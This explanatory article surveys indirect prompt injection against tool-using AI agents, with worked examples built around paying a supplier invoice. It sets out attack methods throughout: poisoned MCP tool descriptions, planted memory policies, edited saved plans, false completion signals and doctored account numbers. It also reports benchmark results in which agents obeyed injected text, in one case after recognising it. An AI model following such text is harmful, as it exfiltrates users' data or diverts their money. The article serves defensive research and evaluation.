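# Prompt injection that changes an AI agent's plan, and the checks made before tools run

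## What is an agent's plan, and how can outside text get into it?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are functions that let it search an inbox, read a file, transfer money or book a room. The user states a request, and the agent works through it by calling tools and reading what they return. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, keeps state over many turns, forms and carries out plans, and changes its environment through tools or through messages to other agents. Because an agent can change its environment, misreading a document can lead it to send money to a stranger, where a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

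Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes instructions into text that a language model will read, and the model follows them. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in an email, a web page or a shared document rather than sending them to the model directly, and the agent reads them while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The paper compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and showed that such text could control whether and how an application called other services.

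### The agent loop

A user might tell an agent to pay the supplier's invoice that arrived by email today and to note the payment in the calendar. The language model inside the agent can only produce text, some of which takes the form of a tool call, which names one tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces the next call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into six steps. The model receives the developer's and the user's prompts, optionally fetches documents from a database, optionally reasons about what to do, and generates a tool call. The environment then executes the call and returns an observation, which joins the context, and the cycle starts again.

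Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) express the same loop in symbols in *ActGuard*. Let q be the user's request and Hₜ the history of calls and results before step t. The model uses q and Hₜ to choose an action aₜ = (fₜ, θₜ), where fₜ is the name of a tool and θₜ its arguments. The executor runs the action and gets an observation oₜ. Adding the pair (aₜ, oₜ) to the end of the history gives Hₜ₊₁. In this description the history only grows, so a sentence that enters at step 2 can still influence the choice at step 9.

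For the invoice, an honest run looks like this:

| Step | Tool call | Where its arguments come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox for the supplier's invoice | The request |
| 2 | Open the invoice | The result of step 1 |
| 3 | Transfer the amount due to the supplier's account | The invoice |
| 4 | Add a calendar entry for the payment | The request and the invoice |

The user never typed the amount or the account number. Reading them off the invoice was part of the job.

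### One step at a time, or the whole plan first

Many agents never write a plan down. They choose one call, read the result and choose again, so their plan is only implied by each next call. This lets an agent adapt, for example by fetching a linked document if the invoice turns out to be there, but it also lets every result the agent reads influence what it does next. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) write the next call as M(T, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, Oₜ)), where M is the model, T is the user's task, and each C is a call with result O. If an attacker changes the single result Oₜ to a doctored O′ₜ, the model can output a different call, C′ₜ₊₁, which serves the attacker.

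Other agents write out the steps before they start, a design called plan-then-execute. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Before it opens the calendar, the assistant commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that sends an email to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry comes too late to add a third call. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), the design is secure only if the agent generates the entire plan before it takes in any external data.

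This condition is easy to break, because a planner that consults retrieved documents or the output of an earlier tool has read untrusted text before it writes step 1. *PlanFlip* (2026) treats a plan as the product of a goal, a context and a role, and describes attacks on each: replacing the objective, reordering the sub-tasks, corrupting the facts the planner relies on, or redefining what the agent is supposed to be. Because the planner writes all the steps from the same inputs, one successful injection can corrupt every step, whereas a step-by-step agent at least reconsiders at each turn.

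Outside text can still influence a plan made by a clean planner. In the calendar example, the assistant commits to its two calls before the body of the email is filled in, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an injection could change that body arbitrarily. Plans can also contain branches. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on systems of several cooperating agents, describes a plan that sends a sub-agent one query if a tool returns a certain value and a different query otherwise. Whoever controls the value can choose between these queries but cannot add a new one. The paper calls this branch steering.

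Security researchers distinguish *control flow*, which is the tools that run and their order, from *data flow*, which is the values passed into those tools. Fixing the plan early protects most of the control flow but does little to protect the data flow.

### Why the model follows text the user never wrote

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the invoice as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in the model enforces a distinction between the user's request and what the supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, wrote. *StruQ* (2024) compares this to an old problem with databases. If an application builds a database command by pasting user input into a string, that input can become part of the command. Databases solved this with prepared statements, which take the command and the data through separate inputs. Language models still have what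 the paper calls an "unsafe-by-design API".

Developers put separators and role labels between the parts and train models to give those labels weight. This training only makes a model less likely to obey the wrong text, whereas a database will not run a value passed through a prepared statement as a command. The *Landscape* survey by Wang and colleagues explains that the model still processes the context as one continuous sequence despite the delimiters, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text and compete with it for the model's attention. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) describes the instructions that effectively drive the agent as the union of the user's and the attacker's.

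OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. The attacker's text need not be a crude order to ignore everything above it. OpenAI's example is an injection that outside researchers reported against ChatGPT in 2025, written as a routine follow-up email about staff restructuring. It worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find little in such an email, and OpenAI compares detecting it to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

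### What the attacker controls

Most work on indirect injection shares a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. The user is honest, and the request means what it appears to mean. In *ActGuard*, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the request, the developer's instructions, the model or the tools' code, but can insert text into some of the content that the agent will read. The attack succeeds if, at any later step, the agent executes a call that achieves the attacker's aim. For example, text that the agent reads in the invoice at step 2 could have no effect on the payment but change the calendar entry later.

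These assumptions exclude some real attacks. Greshake and colleagues describe users who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into their own prompt. This breaks the assumption that the request is honest, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that planning first does not protect against it. The assumption that the tools are sound can also fail. Chu mentions tool servers with instructions hidden in the descriptions of the tools they offer.

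Many studies also narrow what counts as harm. Gong and Deng consider only injections that trigger an unauthorised tool call, not those that only make the agent say something false, because they argue that deleted files and transferred funds are harder to undo than bad text. That limit seems fair, though it leaves out cases that cost people money. In an example from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one hotel's listing contains an injection that makes the model always pick that hotel.

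### Two attacks on one invoice

Suppose an attacker has got a doctored invoice into the user's inbox. In case (a), its text leads the agent to collect private files and email them to an outside address, which the user's request did not call for. This is tool hijacking, and it changes the control flow. Gong and Deng call it function hijacking and define it as a call to a tool that the meaning of the request does not imply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which an agent gathers the month's invoices for the accounting department until instructions in one of the files lead it to read other files and send their contents to the attacker.

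In case (b), the agent takes the steps the user asked for, in the right order, but pays the wrong account. This is argument hijacking, and it changes only the data flow. In Gong and Deng's example, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder, and the agent calls the right tool, delete, on a system directory instead.

Case (b) is harder to catch with an invoice than with a folder. The user who wanted a folder deleted said which one, so a checker can compare the call with the request. But the user who wanted an invoice paid gave no account number, and the only document that contains one is the document the attacker altered. To detect the fraud, a checker would need a trusted record from elsewhere, such as the supplier's account number from the company's last payment. The attacker may not need to include an instruction. If the invoice prints a false account number, an agent that pays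 it has done what the user asked and fallen for the same invoice fraud that human clerks do.

Real attacks do not always fit neatly into (a) or (b). In one of Debenedetti and colleagues' test tasks, an agent has to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of their attacker goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. An agent that pays the bill and then makes a second transfer has added a step, but with a tool the task already required. A rule that limits the agent to the tools it needs would not stop the theft. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack.

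### Where a check can stand

A defender can intervene at three points. The first is before planning, when the system can clean the untrusted text, mark it, or keep it away from the planner. Cleaning the doctored invoice means removing the attacker's words while leaving the amount and account number readable, which is difficult if the attacker supplied the account number.

If an agent writes out its plan first, a verifier can check every step before anything runs. An extra step that emails files would stand out, but a false account number usually would not, because the plan at that stage is only to pay whatever the invoice specifies. If the agent chooses one step at a time, the verifier has no complete plan to check in advance.

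The last chance to check is just before each tool call, when the tool and its actual arguments are both known, and this is where Gong and Deng place their check. A separate planner, which reads only the request and the list of tools, produces a set of expected calls. If the agent's call matches one exactly, the system allows it. If the call uses a tool that is not in the set, the system blocks it, which handles case (a). If the tool is right but the arguments differ, a second model judges whether the difference is harmless. For the invoice, that model would have to review even a legitimate payment, because the separate planner could not have known the account number.

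OpenAI says an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Cleaning the text addresses the source, while checking a tool call before it runs addresses the sink and can still prevent the damage after the text has misled the model.

### Attack success, utility and false alarms

The main measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Studies count success differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case as a success if the agent carried out the malicious actions. In some experiments they try several attacks on each case and count it as a success if any of them works, which can only raise the rate. *PlanFlip* uses a critic, a model that reads the plan and its results, and counts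 the runs that the critic labels as drifted or unsafe.

A low attack success rate means little by itself, because an agent that refuses every request scores zero. Studies therefore also report *utility*, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, both with and without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues use a strict version of utility under attack, in which the agent must finish the user's task and cause none of the attacker's side effects. Utility also helps identify agents that are safe only because they are not capable enough to do the attacker's task. In the same experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked on them.

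Yu and colleagues divide the attack success rate by the utility under attack. A result of 2.93% means 2.93 successful attacks for every 100 tasks that the agent completes. This ratio is useful for comparing defences with similar utility, but less useful at the extremes, because a defence that stops every attack scores zero no matter how few tasks the agent completes.

A check's *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly blocks. A rate that looks negligible per call can make an agent tiresome to use, because a task may take many calls. If a verifier wrongly stops 3% of honest tool calls, and the errors are independent, a task of four calls, like the invoice, has about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task of ten calls has about a 26% chance.

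### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Two sets of test cases dominate this literature. One, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, for 1,054 cases. Each request and each instruction has its own tool. Thirty of the attacker instructions are meant to cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door. The other 32 are meant to steal data by fetching private information and then emailing it out.

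Zhan and colleagues' test assumes that the agent has already made the correct first call. They give the agent a tool result that contains the attacker's instruction and look at what it does next. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the next action is the harmful call. For data theft, GPT-4 simulates the result of the first malicious step, and the attack succeeds only if the agent then sends the data. The main results exclude invalid outputs, such as replies in the wrong format, because they show neither resistance nor compliance.

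Because of this, InjecAgent takes little compute to run and its results are easy to compare across models, but it has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Every test happens in a single turn, and no attack needs more than two steps. The field that the attacker controls contains only the attacker's instruction, whereas a real attacker would probably bury it in a genuine-looking review or email. A further limit, which matters a good deal for checks on tool calls, is that the attacker always wants a different tool from the one the user needed. InjecAgent therefore tests only case (a), and a defence could score perfectly on it and still let the agent pay the wrong account.

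AgentDojo, the work of Debenedetti and colleagues, runs the whole task. It has four simulated environments with 74 tools between them: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent has to decide for itself which tools to call, sometimes in chains of up to 18 calls, and the injections sit in places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Within each environment, every user task meets every attacker goal:

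| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Those numbers are from the first version; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a current total of over 900 combinations. Fixed code checks the state of the environment afterwards, such as whether an email was sent or money was moved, to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that can fool the agent might fool the judge too.

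AgentDojo comes closer to the invoice case than InjecAgent does, but its attacker goals are still complete, separate tasks rather than unnoticed changes to one value in a call the user wanted. The original version also has no images and no sessions in which a user gives the agent several tasks in a row. Without such sessions, it misses a real weakness, because an injection could tell the agent to wait until a later task makes the right tool available. Chu's survey of 116 papers up to April 2026 found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

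The most consequential complaint is that existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo, consist mainly of tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely, as Wang and colleagues argue in the *Landscape* survey. People often want an agent to act on what it finds, for instance by following a configuration file or choosing between two actions based on what a document says. A defence that discards or ignores outside text loses almost no utility on fully specified tasks but fails on these. Newer benchmarks such as AgentDyn, with longer tasks and legitimate third-party instructions, are meant to correct for this. But much of the published evidence comes from the two older benchmarks, whose utility figures are probably too high for the defences that shut out the most text.

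## At which points can injected text change the plan?

InjecAgent and AgentDojo both put the attacker's text in what a tool returns, such as an email that the agent opens halfway through a task. By then the agent has usually read other text that an outsider could have written, including the descriptions of its tools and possibly notes from earlier sessions or a plan that it saved.

Some of these texts are much harder for an attacker to reach than others, and some have effects that last much longer. Chu separates attacks that take effect within one model call from those that last for a session and those that carry over into later sessions. Chu also warns that an attacker can install a payload weeks before it runs.

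### Tool descriptions, which the agent reads first

An agent's context starts with a catalogue of the tools it can choose from. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary prose, and a schema that lists and explains the tool's arguments. Many agents now get these entries through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and that lets anyone run a server offering tools. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that the protocol limits neither the length nor the content of a description. An attacker can therefore write instructions into one, which security researchers call tool poisoning. Text in the description can affect which steps the agent plans, and text in the schema can affect the arguments it fills in.

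The attacker has to control one server that the victim has connected. This doesn't require access to the victim's computer, because people install such servers from public registries or get them through a shared configuration file. The poisoned tool does not have to run. Every attack in *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is designed so that a legitimate tool does the damage. This also gets around permission rules that would stop an unfamiliar tool from touching sensitive files.

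Shaikh and Montaruli tested 45 attack scenarios, 26 of them in tool descriptions, on 18 models. They ran each model in eleven frameworks, the ready-made software that connects a model to its tools, and once without one. Each agent got a harmless request, five legitimate tools for handling files and web requests, a folder with a planted secret, and a connection to the malicious server. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued a call that touched the planted secret or addressed the attacker's endpoint, or if that endpoint received a request.

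Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs, and in 27.2% of those that used ordinary instructions in a description. The secret verifiably reached the attacker in only 12.1% of the successes, or about 2.8% of all valid runs. That last figure probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successes the agent called a tool on the malicious server that only logged the call, and a real attacker could have made that tool collect the data.

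The results depended mostly on the model. The attacks succeeded 49.7% of the time against Amazon's Nova Pro and 0.4% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whereas nine of the twelve setups had overall attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. No framework checked the descriptions for instructions. The AG2 framework's rate was only 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack needed. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the call.

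Results for older models look worse. In *MCPTox*, Wang and colleagues built 1,348 cases on 45 real servers and measured an average attack success rate of 36.5% over 20 model settings. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. They counted the calls each model proposed, without running them. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in *MCPTox* but 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. A gap that large must be due in large part to how each study set up its test, so neither rate should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

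Both studies found that changing a tool call's arguments succeeds more often than making the agent call an unwanted tool. Wang and colleagues measured a 46.7% success rate for changed arguments. Hijacked calls succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for what the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. In Shaikh and Montaruli's results, attacks on how the agent fills in arguments had the highest success rate of any class, 51.9%, though from only about 200 runs. This is a concern for the invoice payment, where a changed payee is also harder to detect than an unwanted tool call.

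The position of the text matters too. When Wang and colleagues moved InjecAgent's instructions from tool results into tool descriptions, the instructions almost never worked. Their explanation is that a tool result stands out because it is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one static entry among many. A low attack success rate on InjecAgent is therefore little evidence that an agent can resist a tool description written to manipulate it.

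An attacker can also change which tool carries out a step without changing the steps themselves. *ToolHijacker*, the attack in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), targets agents that first retrieve a shortlist from a large library of tools and then let the model pick from it. The attacker adds a single entry to the library, with a name and description that influence both the retrieval and the model's pick. The invoice plan would still include a transfer, but it would go through the attacker's tool.

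A poisoned description lasts for as long as the server stays connected, and the agent reads it again at the start of every task. Checking the description at installation is not enough, because none of the frameworks compares a tool's current description with the previous one. Planning before reading any tool results does not help either. Girrens and Wang (2026) note in *SPA* that tool descriptions are normally already in the planner's context, so they can bias the plan. The separate planner that Gong and Deng use to derive a reference plan reads the request and the list of tools, so a poisoned description could corrupt that plan as well.

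### Stored memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users do not have to repeat themselves. A memory system stores facts, summaries or preferences at the end of one session, then adds whatever seems relevant to the context at the start of the next, before the agent plans. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely presents forwarding outgoing invoices to a certain address as a user preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that stores the preference might leak every invoice from then on.

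Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, measured how a malicious policy stored in an agent's memory affects its control flow. They had an agent store one such policy, cleared the conversation, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. Across three models and two frameworks, the agent chose a risky tool over a safe one in 97.2% to 100% of tasks. It broke a required order of steps, such as auditing a transfer before making it, in 52.8% to 69.4% of tasks. With empty or harmless memory, it did neither. When corrected in conversation, the agent relapsed whenever a later task retrieved the policy.

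Those rates come from a setup that favours the attacker, who could talk to the agent and get it to store the policy. The agent's default instructions also told it to prioritise stored preferences over its guidelines, though removing that line still left the rate at 94.4% or higher. When the agent stored a summary of the conversation instead of the original text, the policy survived in only 61.1% to 63.9% of cases, but the attack worked whenever the policy survived.

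The attack in MemoryDojo is closer to what an outsider can do. Yang and colleagues add the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with other tasks for up to 35 sessions in one part of the benchmark and up to 60 in another. This partly fills the gap Chu found in benchmarks for attacks across sessions. In tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, the attack succeeded immediately in 21% to 25% of runs. It succeeded in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system.

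For three of the five systems, the attack was therefore more likely to succeed at some later point than in the session where the agent first read the text. This is partly because there were many later tasks in which it could succeed. The success rate on any single later task was lower, between 7.8% and 21.0%. Still, an agent that ignores an injection at first may act on it in a later session, and a test that ends with the first session would record that attack as a failure.

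When Yang and colleagues tuned the text to each memory system, the share of runs in which the attack later succeeded rose to between 30.1% and 71.0%. The text also spread. If the agent acts on a stored instruction, the memory system may record that action too, and in later sessions the agent finds what looks like an established practice. Deleting the original note would then not be enough to stop the attack.

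Harmless material already in memory can protect against an attack, but not reliably. After Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 earlier conversations into each system, the attack never resurfaced in Letta but still succeeded later in 45.2% of runs with Memora. Xu and colleagues surrounded their malicious policy with 100 harmless records and still measured success rates of at least 91.7%.

### Saved plans

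An agent may also store its plan as text and reread it as it works. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone edits that text in two agents that operate a web browser. Browser-use chooses one step at a time, based on the request and a record of its past steps. Agent-E has a planner that divides the request into sub-tasks and a second component that carries them out in the browser. After each step, the planner compares progress with the plan, adjusts the plan if necessary, and hands over the next sub-task.

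Patlan and colleagues write the planner's context as c = (p, d, k, h, P), where p is the user's request, d is outside data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge, h is the session history and P is the plan. Indirect prompt injection changes d. They use the term *plan injection* for an attack that leaves d unchanged and replaces P with P ⊕ δ, the same plan with the attacker's steps inserted. The planner then treats those steps as part of the plan it made earlier.

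To do this, the attacker needs write access to wherever the agent keeps its context, which is much harder than sending an email. Patlan and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically get this access if the agent keeps its context on the user's device without proper protection, with an outside storage provider, or where a malicious browser extension can reach it. Their experiments gave the attacker this access, so the success rates do not reflect the difficulty of getting it.

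Agent-E was good at rejecting steps unrelated to the request. Its planner has the request in its context and checks the plan against it, so it can reject a step that sends the user's address to an outside site when the request was to search for a recipe. With GPT-4o as the planner, such unrelated steps never succeeded in stealing private data.

When the attacker's steps matched the subject of the task, 35.6% of the attempts to steal data succeeded. The rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker added intermediate steps that made the private data seem necessary for the user's goal. Agent-E's planner checked whether a step was relevant, but a relevant step is not necessarily one the user authorised. Planners are also supposed to add sensible steps as they go, and this one could not distinguish its own additions from plausible steps written by someone else.

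The type of task also mattered. Patlan and colleagues tested four types, with 15 tasks of each and five runs per task. On opinion questions, related injections changed the answer in 94.7% of runs and unrelated ones in 70.7%. On factual questions, the rates were 18.7% and zero. With a factual question, the planner has something to check a false step against, whereas almost any answer to an opinion question could be reasonable. Paying the invoice shares features of both, because the request calls for a payment but doesn't specify the account.

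In a second test, on 45 web tasks, Patlan and colleagues added two common defences: a safety warning in the agent's instructions and markers around text from web pages. These made injections in the pages much less successful, but the most effective edits to stored context still stole data in 46% of attempts on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use. This makes sense because the markers don't label a corrupted plan as untrusted. The results are for GPT-4o, which is an old model by now, and initial experiments suggested that models with stronger reasoning might resist better.

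Agent-E starts each session independently of the last, so a corrupted plan affects only one task. Within that task, the corruption can persist because the planner checks the plan after every step.

### Documents and tool results

Injected text can also enter through any document the agent opens or any result a tool returns during the task. These entry points are the easiest for an attacker to reach. The attacker may only need to send the user an email.

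Suppose the user who wants the supplier's invoice paid also asks the agent to compare the account number with the one used for the last payment. An honest run now has five steps: find the invoice, open it, compare the account numbers, pay, and add the calendar entry. If the agent chooses its steps one at a time, text in the invoice can change the rest of the run in several ways:

| Change | What the agent does | Result |
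|---|---|---|
| A step added | Emails private files to an outside address before paying | The user loses data in a task that never called for sending any |
| A step dropped | Pays without comparing the account numbers | A false account number goes unnoticed |
| Steps reordered | Pays first and compares afterwards | The agent finds the mismatch when the money has gone |
| A false premise | Finds the mismatch but pays anyway, because the invoice claims that the supplier has changed banks | Every step runs in the right order and the attacker still gets paid |

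Only the added step uses a tool the task did not need, so a rule that lists the permitted tools would miss the other changes. Xu and colleagues point out this weakness for reordered steps. A verifier that checks the plan against the expected sequence could catch a missing or misplaced comparison, but not the false premise, which leaves the sequence unchanged.

The effect usually lasts for the rest of the session, since the result stays in the history, but it can last longer if the agent saves what it read. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If the stored text enters the planner's context on Tuesday, an instruction in it can change the new plan. Keeping the text away from the planner prevents this, but the agent may still retrieve the attacker's account number from the stored details and send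 the money there, even though the plan is sound.

### Signals that the task is finished

An agent has to decide when its task is done. In a system of several agents, the orchestrator, which assigns work and collects results, often decides this based on what the other agents report, so a false report can end the task early. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, write the full plan as π = ⟨s₁, …, sₖ⟩ and the steps that run before the early stop as ⟨s₁, …, sⱼ⟩, with j smaller than k.

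The attacker needs to control text that the agent or orchestrator will accept as evidence of progress, such as a tool result or a message from another agent. For the invoice, a false confirmation that the account number has already passed its check could make the agent skip the comparison. A false confirmation of the payment itself could leave the supplier unpaid, with a calendar entry saying the invoice was paid. The effect is confined to one task, but ending that task early may also skip later steps that would have caught the mistake.

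Bappy and colleagues looked for this in 147 recorded runs from TRAIL, a collection of agent traces in which people have labelled the errors. The agents were answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark or fixing software in SWE-Bench Lite. They found plans cut short in 56 of the traces (38.1%). In one, the agent's first search failed, and it settled on an answer without retrieving anything or running steps 2 to 6 of its plan.

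Nobody was attacking the agents when these failures occurred, so the 38.1% figure is not an attack success rate. Bappy and colleagues assume that an attacker could reliably trigger the same failures, but the traces cannot show how often that would work. They also simulated attacks on a system of ten agents, but the results are hard to use because they call prompt injection the most effective attack, at 0.61 to 0.72, while reporting higher rates, 0.81 to 0.86, for attacks that cut the plan short.

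The traces are still good evidence about plans. In these systems a plan is text in the model's context, and it influences the next step in the same way as the text around it. No software compares the steps that ran with the steps the planner listed. All 147 traces received a perfect security score under TRAIL's criteria, so that kind of evaluation would not have flagged the missing steps. An agent that drops five steps after one failed search could also drop them because of a sentence in an invoice. Writing the plan before reading untrusted content therefore protects the control flow only if ordinary code, rather than the model, enforces the plan.

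## How often do attacks on the plan succeed?

Most benchmarks score an attack by what the agent does. *PlanFlip*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, is meant to measure the damage to the plan itself. Its test system has a planner that writes the steps, an executor that simulates them, and a critic that reads the goal, the plan and the results, then labels the plan aligned, drifted or unsafe. One model plays all three roles, a setup developers often choose because it is cheap and simple.

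The attacker's text, disguised as a tool result or a retrieved document, reaches the planner before the planner has written anything. The tests cover 3,479 runs across nine models and four tasks (a financial report, medical information, coding help and a travel plan). The attacks fall into four classes. The third column below shows how each class would apply to the invoice payment, and the last column gives the reported success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.

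| Attack class | What it corrupts | What it could do to the invoice task | Success against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | The objective | The agent plans to export the supplier list instead of paying | 0.90 |
| Priority inversion | The order of steps | The payment comes before the comparison of account numbers | 0.67 |
| Context pollution | The facts the planner relies on | The plan omits the comparison because the supplier has supposedly changed banks | 0.40 |
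| Role confusion | What the agent is supposed to be | The agent plans like an auditor who needs copies of every invoice | 0.75 |

GPT-5 had the highest average attack success rate of the nine models, at 0.68, followed by Qwen-Plus at 0.57 and Grok-3 at 0.41. The rate was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B and exactly zero for DeepSeek-R1. *PlanFlip* concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable, that a critic that uses the same model as the planner cannot detect the attacks that fooled the planner, and that explicit reasoning can protect a model. The data support these conclusions less well than the preprint suggests.

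### An attack "succeeds" when the critic objects

*PlanFlip* counts an attack as successful when the critic flags the plan and as stealthy when the critic labels the plan aligned, so the two rates sum to one. This scoring is odd because it credits an attack for being detected, although in a real system the critic's flag might stop the plan from running. The preprint formally defines the attacker's aim in the opposite way, as moving the plan as far as possible from the goal while the critic still labels it aligned.

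A high success rate may therefore mean a weak planner, a sharp critic, or both. Another measure, StepShift, helps to separate them because it ignores the critic. Let π* be the plan made without an attack and π̂ the plan made with one. Then

StepShift = d(π*, π̂) / max(|π*|, |π̂|)

where d is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one plan into the other, and |π| is the number of steps in a plan. Identical plans score 0, and a complete rewrite scores 1.

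Plans also vary when nobody is attacking, so the unattacked scores matter as much as the attacked ones. Averaged over the four tasks, the results for five of the models look like this:

| Model | Critic objects, no attack | Critic objects, attack | StepShift, no attack | StepShift, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
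| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Attacks changed GPT-5's plans about as much as GPT-4o's, but GPT-5's critic flagged 68% of the attacked plans, while GPT-4o's flagged about 1%. The critics probably account for much of the gap between the two models' attack success rates, though StepShift does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Attacks changed Llama-3.3-70B's plans far more than GPT-5's, yet its attack success rate was zero.

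GPT-5's critic also raises false alarms. It objected to 52% of unattacked travel plans, so its objections to 90% to 100% of attacked ones are hard to interpret. Excluding the travel task, it objected to about 60% of attacked plans and 6% of unattacked ones. The attacks on GPT-5 therefore had an effect, but these results don't show that it was the weakest planner of the nine.

The travel results also weaken *PlanFlip*'s claim that concrete tasks are safer than vague ones. The paper bases this claim on Qwen-Plus, for which it reports attack success rates of 0.81 on the financial report and 0.44 on the travel plan. For GPT-5, the travel plan had the highest rate of the four tasks. The idea is still sensible, and it fits what Patlan and colleagues found with opinion and factual questions, but these data support it poorly.

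DeepSeek-R1's zeros are suspicious because its StepShift was 0.00 on every task even without an attack, whereas every other model's plans varied on at least some tasks. The model may have written the same plan each time, whatever the attacker added, or its plans may have come back empty or in a form that the scoring software could not read. Its poor result in *MCPTox* also makes it hard to believe that the model is generally immune to attack.

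The preprint reports a success rate of 1.00 for all nine models with the critic removed. This rate doesn't measure how often attacks change the plan. Without a critic, nothing in the system can reject a plan, so every attacked plan counts as accepted, whether or not the attack changed it. The preprint also reports a rate of only 0.15 for DeepSeek-R1 in the same configuration, which contradicts the 1.00.

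### Can one injection change every step?

*PlanFlip* claims that one injection in the planner's context can change all n steps of a plan, while an injection in a single tool result can change at most one. It calls this cascade amplification. The claim about the planner is right in principle, but the average StepShift for the models above, excluding DeepSeek-R1, was between 0.54 and 0.73, and some of that is ordinary variation.

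When an agent chooses its steps one at a time, a tool result can affect more than one of them, because the result stays in the agent's history.

The formal definition also exaggerates the damage, because it compares the plans position by position. Suppose an attacker adds one step at the start of the four-step invoice plan. Every original step moves down by one, so the plan counts as changed at every position. By edit distance, the change is one insertion in a plan of five steps, or 0.2. The preprint treats these two measures as equal.

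### What independent judges found

The strongest evidence in *PlanFlip* that attacked plans strayed from the user's goal and still passed the critic's check comes from a further test on 200 runs with GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Two judge models, which were not given the critic's verdict, scored how well each plan served the user's goal from 0 to 1. Unattacked plans scored 1.00, while attacked plans that the critic had approved scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama-3.3-70B.

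The preprint's explanation is less convincing. It argues that the planner and critic share a model, so whatever misleads the planner also misleads the critic. One of its two proposed defences therefore brings in a planner from another model family. But one of the two supposedly independent judges was Llama-3.3-70B itself, and its scores correlated closely (0.943) with those of the other judge, DeepSeek-V3.1. If Llama can give its own corrupted plans low scores, sharing a model cannot be the whole reason that its critic approved them. The critic's three labels may be too coarse for a plan that is mostly right. GPT-5's critic also shares a model with its planner, and it objected most of the time.

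These results all come from simulated tools and from models that their developers have since replaced. They are reasonable evidence that injected text can change a plan without a critic detecting it, but 0.68 is not a usable estimate of how often that happens in a real agent.

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

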